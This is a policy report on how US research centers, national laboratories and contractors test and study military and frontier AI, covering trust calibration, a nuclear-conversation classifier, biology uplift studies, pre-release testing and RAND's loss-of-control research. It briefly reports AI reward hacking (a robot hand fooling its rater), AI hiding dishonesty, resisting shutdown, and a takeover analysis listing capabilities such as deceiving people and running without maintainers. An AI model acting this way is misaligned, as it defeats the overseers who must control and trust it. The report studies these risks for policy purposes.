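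Explanation methods can reveal when a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason. If software recognizes tanks mainly by the snow around them, highlighting the parts of the image it relied on may reveal the error before the software fails on images without snow. DOD writes cautiously that such methods can "sometimes" show when and why a system fails.

The laboratory has also advised on civilian standards. *Response to the NIST RFI on an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, by Kratkiewicz, Staheli and colleagues, suggested ways to make AI more robust and trustworthy while NIST was preparing the framework. DOD's guidebook now tells military testers to use that framework to identify, measure and manage risks. Many others also answered NIST's request for information, so the laboratory's influence on the framework is unknown.

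Much of its AI work with the Air Force takes place in the AI Accelerator, a joint program with the MIT campus. The Air Force planned to contribute $15 million a year, according to Campus Technology's *MIT, Air Force Launch AI Accelerator* (2019). The program has since started more than 20 projects involving over 150 faculty, researchers and students. Air Force personnel work on the research teams and keep in touch with the offices that might use the results.

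Air Guardian, a project on the DAF AI Accelerator list, develops algorithms for what its researchers call guardian autonomy, which is meant to support safe decisions. Another project on the list combines explainable AI with "transparent value alignment", which means matching a machine's aims to those of the people it works with and letting them see that the aims match.

The Accelerator is unusually open for a military program. Its Air Force director told Air & Space Forces Magazine that every project needed a use in society as well as a military one, and the program keeps a public list of its papers. Other scientists can therefore try to reproduce the research, but they can't see how well a method works once the Air Force has adapted it for a combat aircraft, where it may do worse than it did on public data.

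The program's structure also makes independence harder to assess. Because the laboratory is a federally funded center and the MIT campus is not, two researchers on the same project may work under different rules on conflicts of interest and outside work.

### The Software Engineering Institute's response team for AI flaws

A military system can pass its tests and still contain a flaw that someone discovers later. The Software Engineering Institute has handled such flaws in ordinary software for decades. The first computer emergency response team began there, and in 2023 the institute set up a similar team for AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The new team analyzes threats and incidents involving AI and leads research on how to respond to them, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering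 Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*.

A flaw in one AI model can affect dozens of products built on it, but the person who finds it often tells only one company. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes FLARE-AI, a free, open-source website that the institute helped build with outside researchers. Anyone can report an AI flaw by filling in a form on the site, which turns the answers into a standard report that software can read. The user chooses who should get the report.

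If the user chooses the institute, its experts review the report and look for other products with the same weakness. They then arrange for the affected companies to learn of the flaw and, where appropriate, publish a notice with a CVE number. A military office that uses one of those products can look up the notice. Unlike MITRE's confidential scheme for sharing AI incidents, this process can warn people who don't belong to a sharing group.

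The institute's process works best for flaws with a clear fix, such as a faulty login page, which a company can usually patch. If a model reveals secrets whenever a request is worded a certain way, the company may have to retrain it or add a filter, and a slightly different wording may get around both. The university's account describes how the process should work but doesn't give the number of reports or repairs, so it is unclear how often the process succeeds.

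### Measuring whether soldiers trust AI the right amount

The Software Engineering Institute has also taken up the concern CNA raised in 2019 about trusting AI too much or too little. In 2023, it and DOD's research and engineering office launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). Trust is calibrated when people rely on a machine as much as its strengths and weaknesses justify. Carnegie Mellon University noted that no established standards existed for testing or measuring calibrated trust.

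Suppose the vehicle-spotting software is right 98% of the time in daylight but only 70% of the time at dusk. A soldier who always accepts its answer will be wrong 30% of the time at dusk, while one who always rechecks will waste time all day. A soldier with calibrated trust accepts most answers in daylight and checks them at dusk. Testers could measure this by comparing how often soldiers rely on the software with how often it is right. They would need to compare each condition separately, because too much trust at dusk and too little at noon could cancel out in an overall average.

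CaTE's main public product, *Guidebook for the Development and TEVV of LAWS to Promote Trustworthiness* (Mellinger, Brooks and colleagues, 2025), applies the idea to weapons. It recommends ways to develop and test lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, and covers both how trustworthy the weapon is and how much its operator trusts it. These can differ, since a polished display may lead an operator to trust the software more than its reliability warrants.

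The CaTE effort also includes work outside the institute. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied trust in AI-enabled weapons at the Army's Armaments Center in New Jersey. The Army laboratory's involvement is a good sign that the military wants to use the measurements, but it doesn't yet show that trust measured in a study predicts what soldiers do in combat.

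Soldiers can calibrate their trust in a machine only if someone knows how reliable it is. Richard and colleagues make this point about AI agents, whose performance changes as their memory grows. For very rare failures, there may be no reliable figure to give soldiers, and after a long run of correct answers people can stop checking before the first serious mistake.

### What outsiders can judge

Outsiders can assess these centers' methods fairly well because the guidebooks, many of Lincoln Laboratory's papers, and the code of FLARE-AI are public. But they can seldom find out how carefully a program applied a method or what the results were.

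There is a good reason for much of this secrecy. If a report revealed that a drone misses vehicles under a certain kind of netting, an enemy could use that netting to hide its vehicles. But people need the same details to judge a test result. An official's claim that software was right 99% of the time means little to the public without the number of trials, the test conditions, and the software version.

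Some people with access do report to the public. DOT&E runs DOD's operational testing, in which troops try a system under realistic conditions. The office must by law produce an annual report, and the latest is the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). GAO's auditors can examine files that journalists cannot, and they have also reviewed DOD's work on responsible AI. From outside government, the Center for a New American Security's review of AI testing, *Safe and Effective* (2025), calls for rigorous ways to ensure that military AI meets technical standards and complies with policy.

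A researcher who wanted to compare a secret military result with public research on other AI systems would often find nothing suitable. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 8,208 studies on benchmarks for language models in 2025, up from 54 in 2022. Only about 2% concerned defense, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biological threats described in text.

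Outside checks are more valuable because IDA's researchers both help write DOD's testing guidance and support the same office's assessments of weapons programs. They know the guidance well but may be slow to notice its mistakes. DOD could make outside checks easier, without helping an enemy much, by publishing the number of trials, the number of failures and the date of the version tested while keeping the test conditions secret. Readers could then at least do the calculation for rare failures themselves.

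## How national laboratories test AI models for nuclear and biological danger

A company that builds a frontier model can test for many dangers on its own, but it cannot check whether the model gives accurate help with a nuclear weapon, because its staff are not legally allowed to know the right answers. Most of the people who do know them work at the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, all but one of which are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs).

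### What the laboratories know that companies may not

According to Gallo, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge began during the Second World War as part of the effort to build the atomic bomb. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia now work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and tries to stop others from acquiring them. US law treats information about designing and making such weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it until the government declassifies it.

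Suppose a model gives a tester a figure for some step in a nuclear weapon's design. A correct figure might save a bomb-maker months of work, while a wrong one would waste their time. Physicists at the company that built the model can't tell whether the figure is right, and a Los Alamos physicist who can may not be free to tell them, because confirming a correct guess gives away the secret. A private testing firm could hire retired weapons scientists, but they must keep the same secrets for life.

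Much of the science relevant to biological danger is published in journals, so private firms can do a good deal of the testing, and the laboratories have less of an advantage than they do with nuclear danger.

### A classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons

Anthropic and the NNSA began working together in April 2024. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year testing its Claude models for dangerous answers in a secure environment. The two then built a program, called a classifier, that labels conversations on nuclear subjects as concerning or harmless.

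Both sides had something to hide. The NNSA had to protect classified facts, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They got around this in four steps:

1. The NNSA drew up a list of signs that separate talk of weapons development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of classification that allowed Anthropic to see it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
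3. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 in all according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and ran the classifier on them.
4. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels against the correct ones, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the test.

The method lets a company act on secret knowledge without receiving it. But neither partner can check the whole system, because Anthropic does not see the secrets behind the list and the NNSA does not see the real conversations.

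In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic took the result to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate teaching or research, but the test was too small to show that. If *h* is the share of concerning prompts, the overall accuracy is 1 − 0.052*h*. An accuracy of 0.962 gives an *h* of about 73%, so only about 81 of the 300 prompts were harmless. As with the Army's drone software, finding no errors in 81 trials rules out only error rates above roughly 3/81, or 3.7%.

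The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of real conversations. Events in the Middle East had led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second program, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly labeled these as harmless.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier worked in real use, where it caught deliberately suspicious prompts from some of the company's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test, because the testers didn't write their prompts with the classifier in mind. But they were trying to look dangerous, which a person with real plans would avoid.

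### What happens when dangerous requests are very rare

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare enough. If a company screens 10 million conversations and 100 of them come from people seeking help with a nuclear weapon (both numbers are invented), a classifier that detects 94.8% of dangerous conversations will find about 95 and miss about five. The number of harmless conversations it flags depends on its false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations it wrongly labels as concerning.

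| False-positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Flagged conversations per dangerous one found |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | About 300,000 | About 3,200 |
| 0.1% | About 10,000 | About 106 |
| 0.001% | About 100 | About 2 |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent for most purposes, more than 99% of the flags here would be mistakes. Anthropic's artificial test cannot show which row applies, because a perfect score on 81 harmless prompts is compatible with all three. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.001% would take about 300,000 harmless conversations without a false flag.

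A second check helps a great deal. Suppose it dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones. In the middle row, the 10,000 false alarms shrink to 100 and about 90 dangerous conversations remain, so nearly half of the conversations that reach a human reviewer are dangerous. However, the company now misses about ten of the 100 dangerous conversations instead of five. The calculation assumes that the second check doesn't tend to make mistakes on the same conversations as the first.

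A false alarm does little harm if a reviewer dismisses it in a few minutes. But if the flag cuts off the conversation, nuclear engineering students will lose help with their coursework, a drawback that Anthropic acknowledges.

Once the classifier is in use, false alarms are also much easier to count than misses. The company can have people read a sample of the conversations it flagged, but they would have to search nearly 10 million unflagged conversations to find the five it missed.

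### Biology at the laboratory bench

In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of "uplift" in laboratory biology, the improvement in a person's performance that comes from using AI (OpenAI 2024). OpenAI's earlier research had used written tasks, which show whether someone can describe a procedure but not whether they can do it with real samples. In the new study, experts and novices would do standard, safe laboratory tasks that stood in for more dangerous ones. They could talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o or show it their equipment through a camera.

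President Biden's 2023 order on AI gave the Energy Department's laboratories a role in evaluating frontier models. Los Alamos National Laboratory set up an AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group and argued that the department was well suited to the work because of its data, computers and staff.

Los Alamos National Laboratory published the results a year later in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025). Guided by AI, nonexperts had worked on engineering bacteria to produce insulin and then purifying the insulin. The laboratory concluded that AI can improve novices' skills in complex experiments, for malicious purposes as well as good ones.

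That is a notable conclusion from a partner of the company, but the laboratory's summary omits how many people took part, how many succeeded, and how they compared with people who had only the internet. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell how much the AI helped beyond what a determined beginner would have found in a search engine or a video.

Bench studies are also slow. Private testers can move much faster with written and computer-based tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, had access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026, with the biology filter turned off. On its tests of expert knowledge, the model scored above all the human experts. It also did well on agent tasks, though SecureBio considered those results less conclusive. A company can use results like these before it releases a model. A year-long bench study is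 better evidence about what people can do with AI, but by the time it ends, people are using newer models.

### Testing under the voluntary agreements of 2026

AI companies' main contact for government testing is NIST's AI center, which began as the AI Safety Institute. The government has since renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the companies that let the center examine models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

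Developers often give the center models with weakened safeguards or none. Testers can then see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, which matters because users sometimes find ways around refusals. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where laboratory scientists can compare a model's answers with what they know.

The laboratories are linked to this work through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the center convenes. Its founding members in 2024 included the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories. Experts from across government may join an evaluation, and they regularly give the center feedback. NIST does not break down its total of 40 evaluations, so the public cannot tell how many concerned nuclear or biological weapons or which laboratories took part.

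Private firms write some of the tests. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the company Scale AI worked with the center on 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got half the questions right. The best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use. The questions stay private so that developers cannot train models on them.

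Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on reviewing models before release, gives the laboratories no explicit role. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to qualify. The order does not name the Energy Department, although "other agencies" may help as appropriate. Three days later, a presidential memorandum asked the energy secretary and others to work with companies on securing data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that this work could include joint testing.

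The voluntary framework that followed in August may reach further. The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Next Web reported that the framework itself is unclassified, but the benchmarks and thresholds behind it are classified. People briefed on it told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and "national security risks". The framework does not clearly define that phrase, which could include nuclear and biological weapons. Officials from several parts of the administration will conduct the reviews. For now, the laboratories' tests for nuclear and biological danger depend on the NIST agreements and on their own arrangements with companies.

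The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, and that is a serious gap for this kind of danger. Anthropic can screen Claude's conversations with the nuclear classifier because they pass through the company's computers, but someone who runs an open model on a private machine can leave the classifier out.

### Laboratories that are also customers and partners

The same laboratories use AI from the companies whose models they test, and help build more of it. A 2025 law gave the Energy Department $150 million to bring its laboratories and industry together to create "transformational artificial intelligence models", according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Los Alamos, which studied the biological risks of OpenAI's models, also runs them on its Venado supercomputer for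 national security research. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that, besides looking for dangers, the NNSA and Anthropic were seeking ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret settings.

The Department of Energy, which oversees the laboratories, promotes AI through the Genesis Mission, its program to speed up science. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counted 297 projects in the first year. NIST, which houses the testing center, joined the program in August (NIST, 2026).

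A laboratory that relies on a company's model may be inclined, without falsifying any result, to describe a flaw as fixable or to report it only privately. The company can also decline to renew a voluntary agreement after an embarrassing report. The conflict-of-interest rules for FFRDCs offer little protection here, because the sponsor also has an interest in AI's success.

The laboratories and companies reply that the work needs both of them. Anthropic argues that the government brings knowledge of weapons and the company brings technical skill, and for nuclear testing it is hard to see who could replace either. Los Alamos can add that its own research program paid for the biology study, while OpenAI supplied models and advice. A laboratory that plans to put a model near nuclear secrets also has a strong reason of its own to find the model's faults first. These are good reasons to let the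 laboratories do the testing, but weaker reasons for outsiders to trust that an unwelcome finding would be made public.

Using the companies' models also creates a security risk. CSIS warns that when laboratories and AI companies share computing environments, a spy who wants only a company's trade secrets might come close to nuclear work. Officials could mistake the theft for an attack on nuclear systems and respond more forcefully than the theft warranted.

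The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the June order the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which ones meet it. The paper recommends that DOD appoint some of its own research centers, such as Lincoln Laboratory and one run by MITRE, as outside assessors. These centers take no money from developers, so they have no stake in the outcome, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal suits cyber testing, which is what the order covers, but for nuclear questions the assessors would still need the Energy Department's weapons scientists.

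A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems (Roll Call, 2026). Companies could no longer withdraw to avoid an unwelcome test, but the reviewers would work for the department that runs the Genesis Mission.

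## Catastrophic risk and loss of control in government-commissioned studies

In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which ordered the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess the risk of a global catastrophe. The Department of Homeland Security bought the analysis from the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, one of the FFRDCs that RAND runs. The resulting study is the clearest case of a US agency paying such a center to study whether AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. RAND has since published much more on loss of control, but it is unclear how much of that work any agency paid for.

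### What Congress asked for

U.S. federal law now defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, and an existential risk as one that could lead to human extinction. The law's examples are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and "emerging technologies". It does not mention AI by name, and Congress passed it only a month after the release of ChatGPT.

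According to PolicyRisk's *Report Required*, a summary of the law, Congress required the government to estimate catastrophic risks over the next 30 years, including how likely they are. The first report was due in December 2023. RAND announced its assessment ten months after that deadline, in the newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024). Reports are due every ten years, with the next in December 2033. That interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes but too long for AI, because models become outdated within months.

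### An assessment with no number for AI

The Department of Homeland Security's science directorate paid for *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) based on a review of unclassified literature. They counted four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies or governments, and reduced human capability, which includes people's health and their control over their surroundings. An event could therefore count as a catastrophe even if it killed few people.

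They could calculate a probability for some hazards. From the geological record, they put the chance of a supereruption at 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about 0.2% over 30 years. They gave no figure for AI and called the likelihood "deeply uncertain", a technical term for cases in which analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the relevant forces interact, what probabilities to use or how to value the outcomes.

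Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not relying on probabilities. The evidence on some hazards, including AI, is so thin that even a careful poll of experts would deserve little confidence. The six hazards also arise in such different ways that ranking them by a single number would be more misleading than informative.

The study did include some poll results. In one poll, 80 people, 32 of them with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. That is about 25 times the figure for a supereruption, but the comparison means little because the supereruption figure is based on traces of past eruptions and the AI figure on opinion. The decision not to give a number of its own was defensible, although it left FEMA without the estimate Congress had asked for.

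*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a May 2026 brief from Georgetown's CSET, still found little evidence. Lohn recommended tools for handling uncertainty that do not require asking experts for a probability.

Willis and colleagues described how disasters might unfold instead of estimating their probabilities. They argued that AI has no physical force of its own and mainly makes existing dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". Malicious people may use it, or it may influence important systems in ways that conflict with human goals. In one nuclear scenario, a decision aid falsely reports an enemy attack and a leader orders retaliation. AI might also help someone design a dangerous pathogen, though the person would still have to make it.

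The AI chapter also covers failures that involve no attacker. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball, with a person watching through a camera and rewarding success. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to have grabbed the ball. Willis and colleagues also cited research in which attempts to train dishonesty out of an AI system risked making it better at hiding its dishonesty.

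### The chapter's weak treatment of loss of control

Willis and colleagues were much more skeptical about AI taking power from people altogether. They found "no compelling evidence" that this could happen within 30 years and called such scenarios thought exercises. But they had also written that there was little evidence about AI risk in general, so the lack of evidence for a takeover is a poor reason to expect that none will occur. The two works they cite on this point, an article about AI consciousness and a paper questioning whether language models gain new abilities suddenly, do not address whether an AI could take control.

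Their skepticism is also hard to reconcile with their own definition of catastrophe. They wrote that even if people lost control of a highly capable AI, it would be unclear how a catastrophe would follow. But their definition includes people's loss of control over their surroundings as one of four kinds of harm. If an AI made the important decisions and nobody could overrule it, people would already have suffered that harm, whether or not anyone died.

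They were also inconsistent about the trend. Their summary table lists the risk from AI as increasing over the next decade, but in the text they write that the uncertainty is too large to judge any change with confidence.

The assessment's most practical gap is what to do after something goes wrong. For each hazard, Willis and colleagues listed ways to prevent it, interrupt it, reduce the damage and recover. For supervolcanoes they even mentioned untested ideas such as "stratospheric tents" to contain the erupted material. For AI they suggested safer development, human oversight and a way to roll systems back, but they left the entry on reducing damage blank and marked response and recovery "not applicable" because the possible outcomes were too uncertain. Yet the same law requires FEMA to plan for the survivors of a catastrophe and to run an exercise, and the assessment gives emergency planners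 no AI response to practice.

The assessment offers some evidence that an FFRDC can reach conclusions its leaders might not prefer. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had argued that preventing human extinction could be extremely valuable even if extinction was very unlikely. Willis and colleagues quoted his argument, thanked him for his advice, and still gave the AI takeover scenario little weight. That counts against the suspicion that the views of Matheny or RAND's donors determine its researchers' conclusions about AI.

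In *Global Existential Risks*, a review of the assessment, Pielke credited its quality to the FFRDC arrangement. He wrote that the work was done "far from the reach of political appointees", unlike the government's climate assessment, which the White House organized. The distance was smaller than he suggests, since the assessment's acknowledgments thank several officials at the sponsoring department for their advice. Pielke also recommended updating the assessment every year or two, which would help most with AI.

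### RAND's test of whether AI could kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which asked the narrower question of whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Catastrophes that left a viable population did not count. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described the approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

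Vermeer writes that he proposed the project himself, and his article names no funder. The study therefore began differently from the 2024 assessment, which the Department of Homeland Security requested, and the study may not have been FFRDC work.

| Scenario | Main obstacle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not reach everyone, and the resulting winter would probably leave survivors | No plausible route to extinction |
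| Engineered pathogens | A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and isolated groups would avoid infection | Possible, but the researchers could not judge how likely |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | Someone would have to make a few hundred megatons of powerful greenhouse gases without being stopped | A real extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

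In Vermeer's summary, it would be very hard, though not impossible, for AI to wipe out humanity. The full study is less reassuring. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, the researchers called the heating scenario a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis. They also noted that the methods could work together. A pathogen would not have to be as deadly if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors had gathered.

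The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and a way to keep running after its human maintainers had died. This list is probably the most useful result, because researchers can look for signs of each item without estimating the probability of extinction. Keeping data centers and power plants running without people is much harder than deceiving someone.

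The method is better at showing that a particular weapon could not cause extinction than at showing that AI could not. The researchers could calculate how many people would survive a disease, but they could not show that an AI more capable than them would choose one of the three means of extinction they studied. Loss of control also requires much less than extinction. A system that controlled a country's communications, money and weapons could govern people without killing most of them, and the survivors might be unable to remove it. If it later set out to kill everyone, it could take as long as it needed.

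Vermeer rejected stopping AI development as a precaution, because people value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He recommended AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, and better surveillance for pandemics. Most of these measures, like the power station security MITRE argued for, would help whether the threat came from an AI, a government or a terrorist group. They would do less to keep an AI under human control.

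### A commercial firm's action plan

The State Department hired an ordinary contractor, Gladstone AI, to study advanced AI. The firm was founded in 2022 to advise government departments on AI. According to DailyAI, it spent a year on *An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI*, with $250,000 of federal money. At the price DOD's study centers charged in 2018, that sum would have paid for about nine months of one researcher's work.

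Gladstone was far more alarmed than RAND. It warned that advanced AI could destabilize the world in ways "reminiscent of the introduction of nuclear weapons". Its two main categories of risk were the deliberate use of AI as a weapon and the unintended consequences of AI itself. DailyAI remarked that Gladstone clearly did not share the more relaxed views of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher. Gladstone and LeCun disagree about how dangerous AI is, and Gladstone could not have settled that question by consulting more experts who already agreed with it.

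The action plan probably differs from RAND's assessment partly because the two had different assignments. Congress asked how large the risks were, so RAND's researchers could answer that they did not know. An action plan has to recommend actions, and it is hard to justify drastic ones while calling the danger unknowable.

A firm that sells advice on AI risk has a commercial reason to find the risk serious and to seek another contract. The rules for FFRDCs are meant to reduce such conflicts of interest, although RAND also earns money from studying risks. But a small firm can take up a new subject without fitting it into a center's approved mission. The State Department's contractor gave it specific proposals for emergencies that RAND's researchers considered too uncertain to plan for, but was less cautious than RAND in its account of the evidence.

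### RAND's later work on losing control

In March 2025 a RAND expert addressed the question that RAND's 2024 assessment had set aside. He told lawmakers that an AI with advanced programming skills might "break out of the box", act beyond human control and resist being turned off, The Washington Times (2025) reported. He was discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks.

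Nine months after the assessment called response and recovery inapplicable, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) set out how governments and companies could prepare. It found no agreement on which model abilities should cause concern or when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection depended mainly on the companies' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks.

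They recommended that governments agree on a definition, consider requiring incident reports, protect whistleblowers and track large computing resources. They also recommended that companies rehearse whom to alert and prepare ways to contain a system quickly. They warned that ordinary security software may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI has already gained control of significant resources. These proposals do not depend on knowing the probability of an incident, which weakens the earlier argument that uncertainty made such planning impractical.

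RAND also had people practice the decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents and had to work out what the attack meant and recommend a response. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, about a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. Such exercises can reveal confusion about who is in charge, but they are not evidence that the scenario is likely, because the designers choose what happens.

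*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) covers the most extreme options. Vermeer, who described himself as skeptical of AI doom, examined three responses to a rogue AI that had spread around the world: disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere, shutting down the global internet, and deploying specialized AI against it. The first two would also cut off many of the systems that hospitals, banks and emergency services depend on, which is a strong argument for acting before a rogue system spreads.

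Other RAND work considers how to live with AI risk over the long term. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race to AGI, but without restricting the pace of development. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for resilience because damaging incidents may become a persistent problem. Both approaches depend on a society being able to absorb failures and recover, which may not be possible if it loses control of a very capable system.

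In RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 American experts to find the most promising ways to make an AI catastrophe, including loss of human control, less likely. They did so because it was still unclear how well the various legal and policy measures would work.

RAND's web page for Somani and colleagues' study lists no funder. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI is in a division with philanthropic supporters, so donors may have paid for some of this work, but an agency could have commissioned an individual study. Without a named sponsor for each study, readers cannot tell how much of RAND's work on loss of control is FFRDC research.

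### Why agencies may have bought little of this research

At the other centers, the public work most relevant to loss of control usually addresses narrower questions. IDA and DOD ask whether a commander can stop a particular weapon, MITRE catalogues what attackers do, and the national laboratories test individual models for dangerous knowledge. These centers may have done more work on loss of control that is secret or appears under another name, so the government could know more than the public research shows.

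The best explanation is probably that sponsors have their own missions, such as fielding weapons or protecting nuclear secrets, and no agency's main duty is to prepare for a general-purpose AI that escapes control. The 2022 act came closest to creating such a duty, but it grouped AI with five other hazards and required a report only once a decade.

Secrecy is a weaker explanation, because while test results on a frontier model's nuclear knowledge may have to stay classified, a plan for who should call whom in an emergency usually does not. RAND was able to publish even its paper on electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the internet.

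Lack of demand was a better explanation in 2022 than it is now. In January 2026, Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu met experts from RAND and other organizations to discuss warning signs of loss of control and how to prepare for it, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026). In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research found the term in a California law, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but warned that policymakers had no shared understanding of what it meant in practice. An FFRDC study also requires a willing agency or a law, so interest from individual members of Congress is not enough to produce one.

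Doubt about the danger has probably also played a part, and it has some basis. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). But Axios also reported that AI agents had recently acted autonomously and maliciously in ways that resembled this scenario. Such incidents make it harder to treat the subject as purely philosophical, even if none came close to a global catastrophe.

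Doubt about catastrophic risks is also a weak reason not to study them. Willis and colleagues themselves called for more federally funded research to reduce the uncertainty. If agencies wait for better evidence before funding research, that evidence will have to come from AI companies, donor-funded research or an accident. In May 2026 Ross Gruetzemacher of the Transformative Futures Institute still found very little work on what to do once an AI is operating outside human control.

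## How the Congressional Research Service analyzes AI for legislators

A congressional aide can send a question about AI to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) without a contract or sponsor. CRS analysts work for every member and committee, regardless of party. Members who disagree with each other all have to trust the answers, so the analysts explain Congress's options on AI without saying which they favor.

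### From a question to an answer

Much of this work never becomes public. The Congressional Research Service writes confidential memoranda for individual offices, gives briefings, runs seminars and sends experts to testify. Its analysts may not discuss one office's request with another office or outsiders, so a legislator can, in the agency's words, "float an unusual idea" in private. For example, a senator considering a license requirement for large AI models can hear the objections before any rival or lobbyist knows of her interest.

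Analysts also write general papers for all members. A full report can run to dozens of pages. An "In Focus" covers one subject in two pages, an "Insight" is a short paper on a recent event, and a "Legal Sidebar" is a short analysis of a point of law. Analysts must check every statement of fact, and each paper goes through what CRS calls a "multi-layered review process".

For most of the service's history, outsiders could get these papers only from a member of Congress or from private collections. A March 2018 spending law, Public Law 115-141, made the general papers public, and the Congressional Research Service website now offers every version published since that year. The papers moved in March 2025 to Congress.gov, where people look up bills, according to the Library of Congress' *The 2025 Congress.gov Top 25 and Year in Review* (2026). Outsiders still cannot consult the authors, according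 to the Congressional Research Service's *ABOUT SITE & FAQs* page.

### Neutrality, balance and accuracy

An analyst is neutral if she takes no side on what Congress should do. She is balanced if she reports what each side says, and accurate if what she writes is true, including her account of how well the evidence supports each side.

These aims can conflict. Suppose a company says its model cannot help anyone make a weapon, and independent testers show that it can. If an analyst gives both claims equal space, her report is balanced but leaves readers misinformed. If she writes that the testers are right, her report is accurate and still neutral because it recommends nothing, but the company's allies in Congress may call her partisan.

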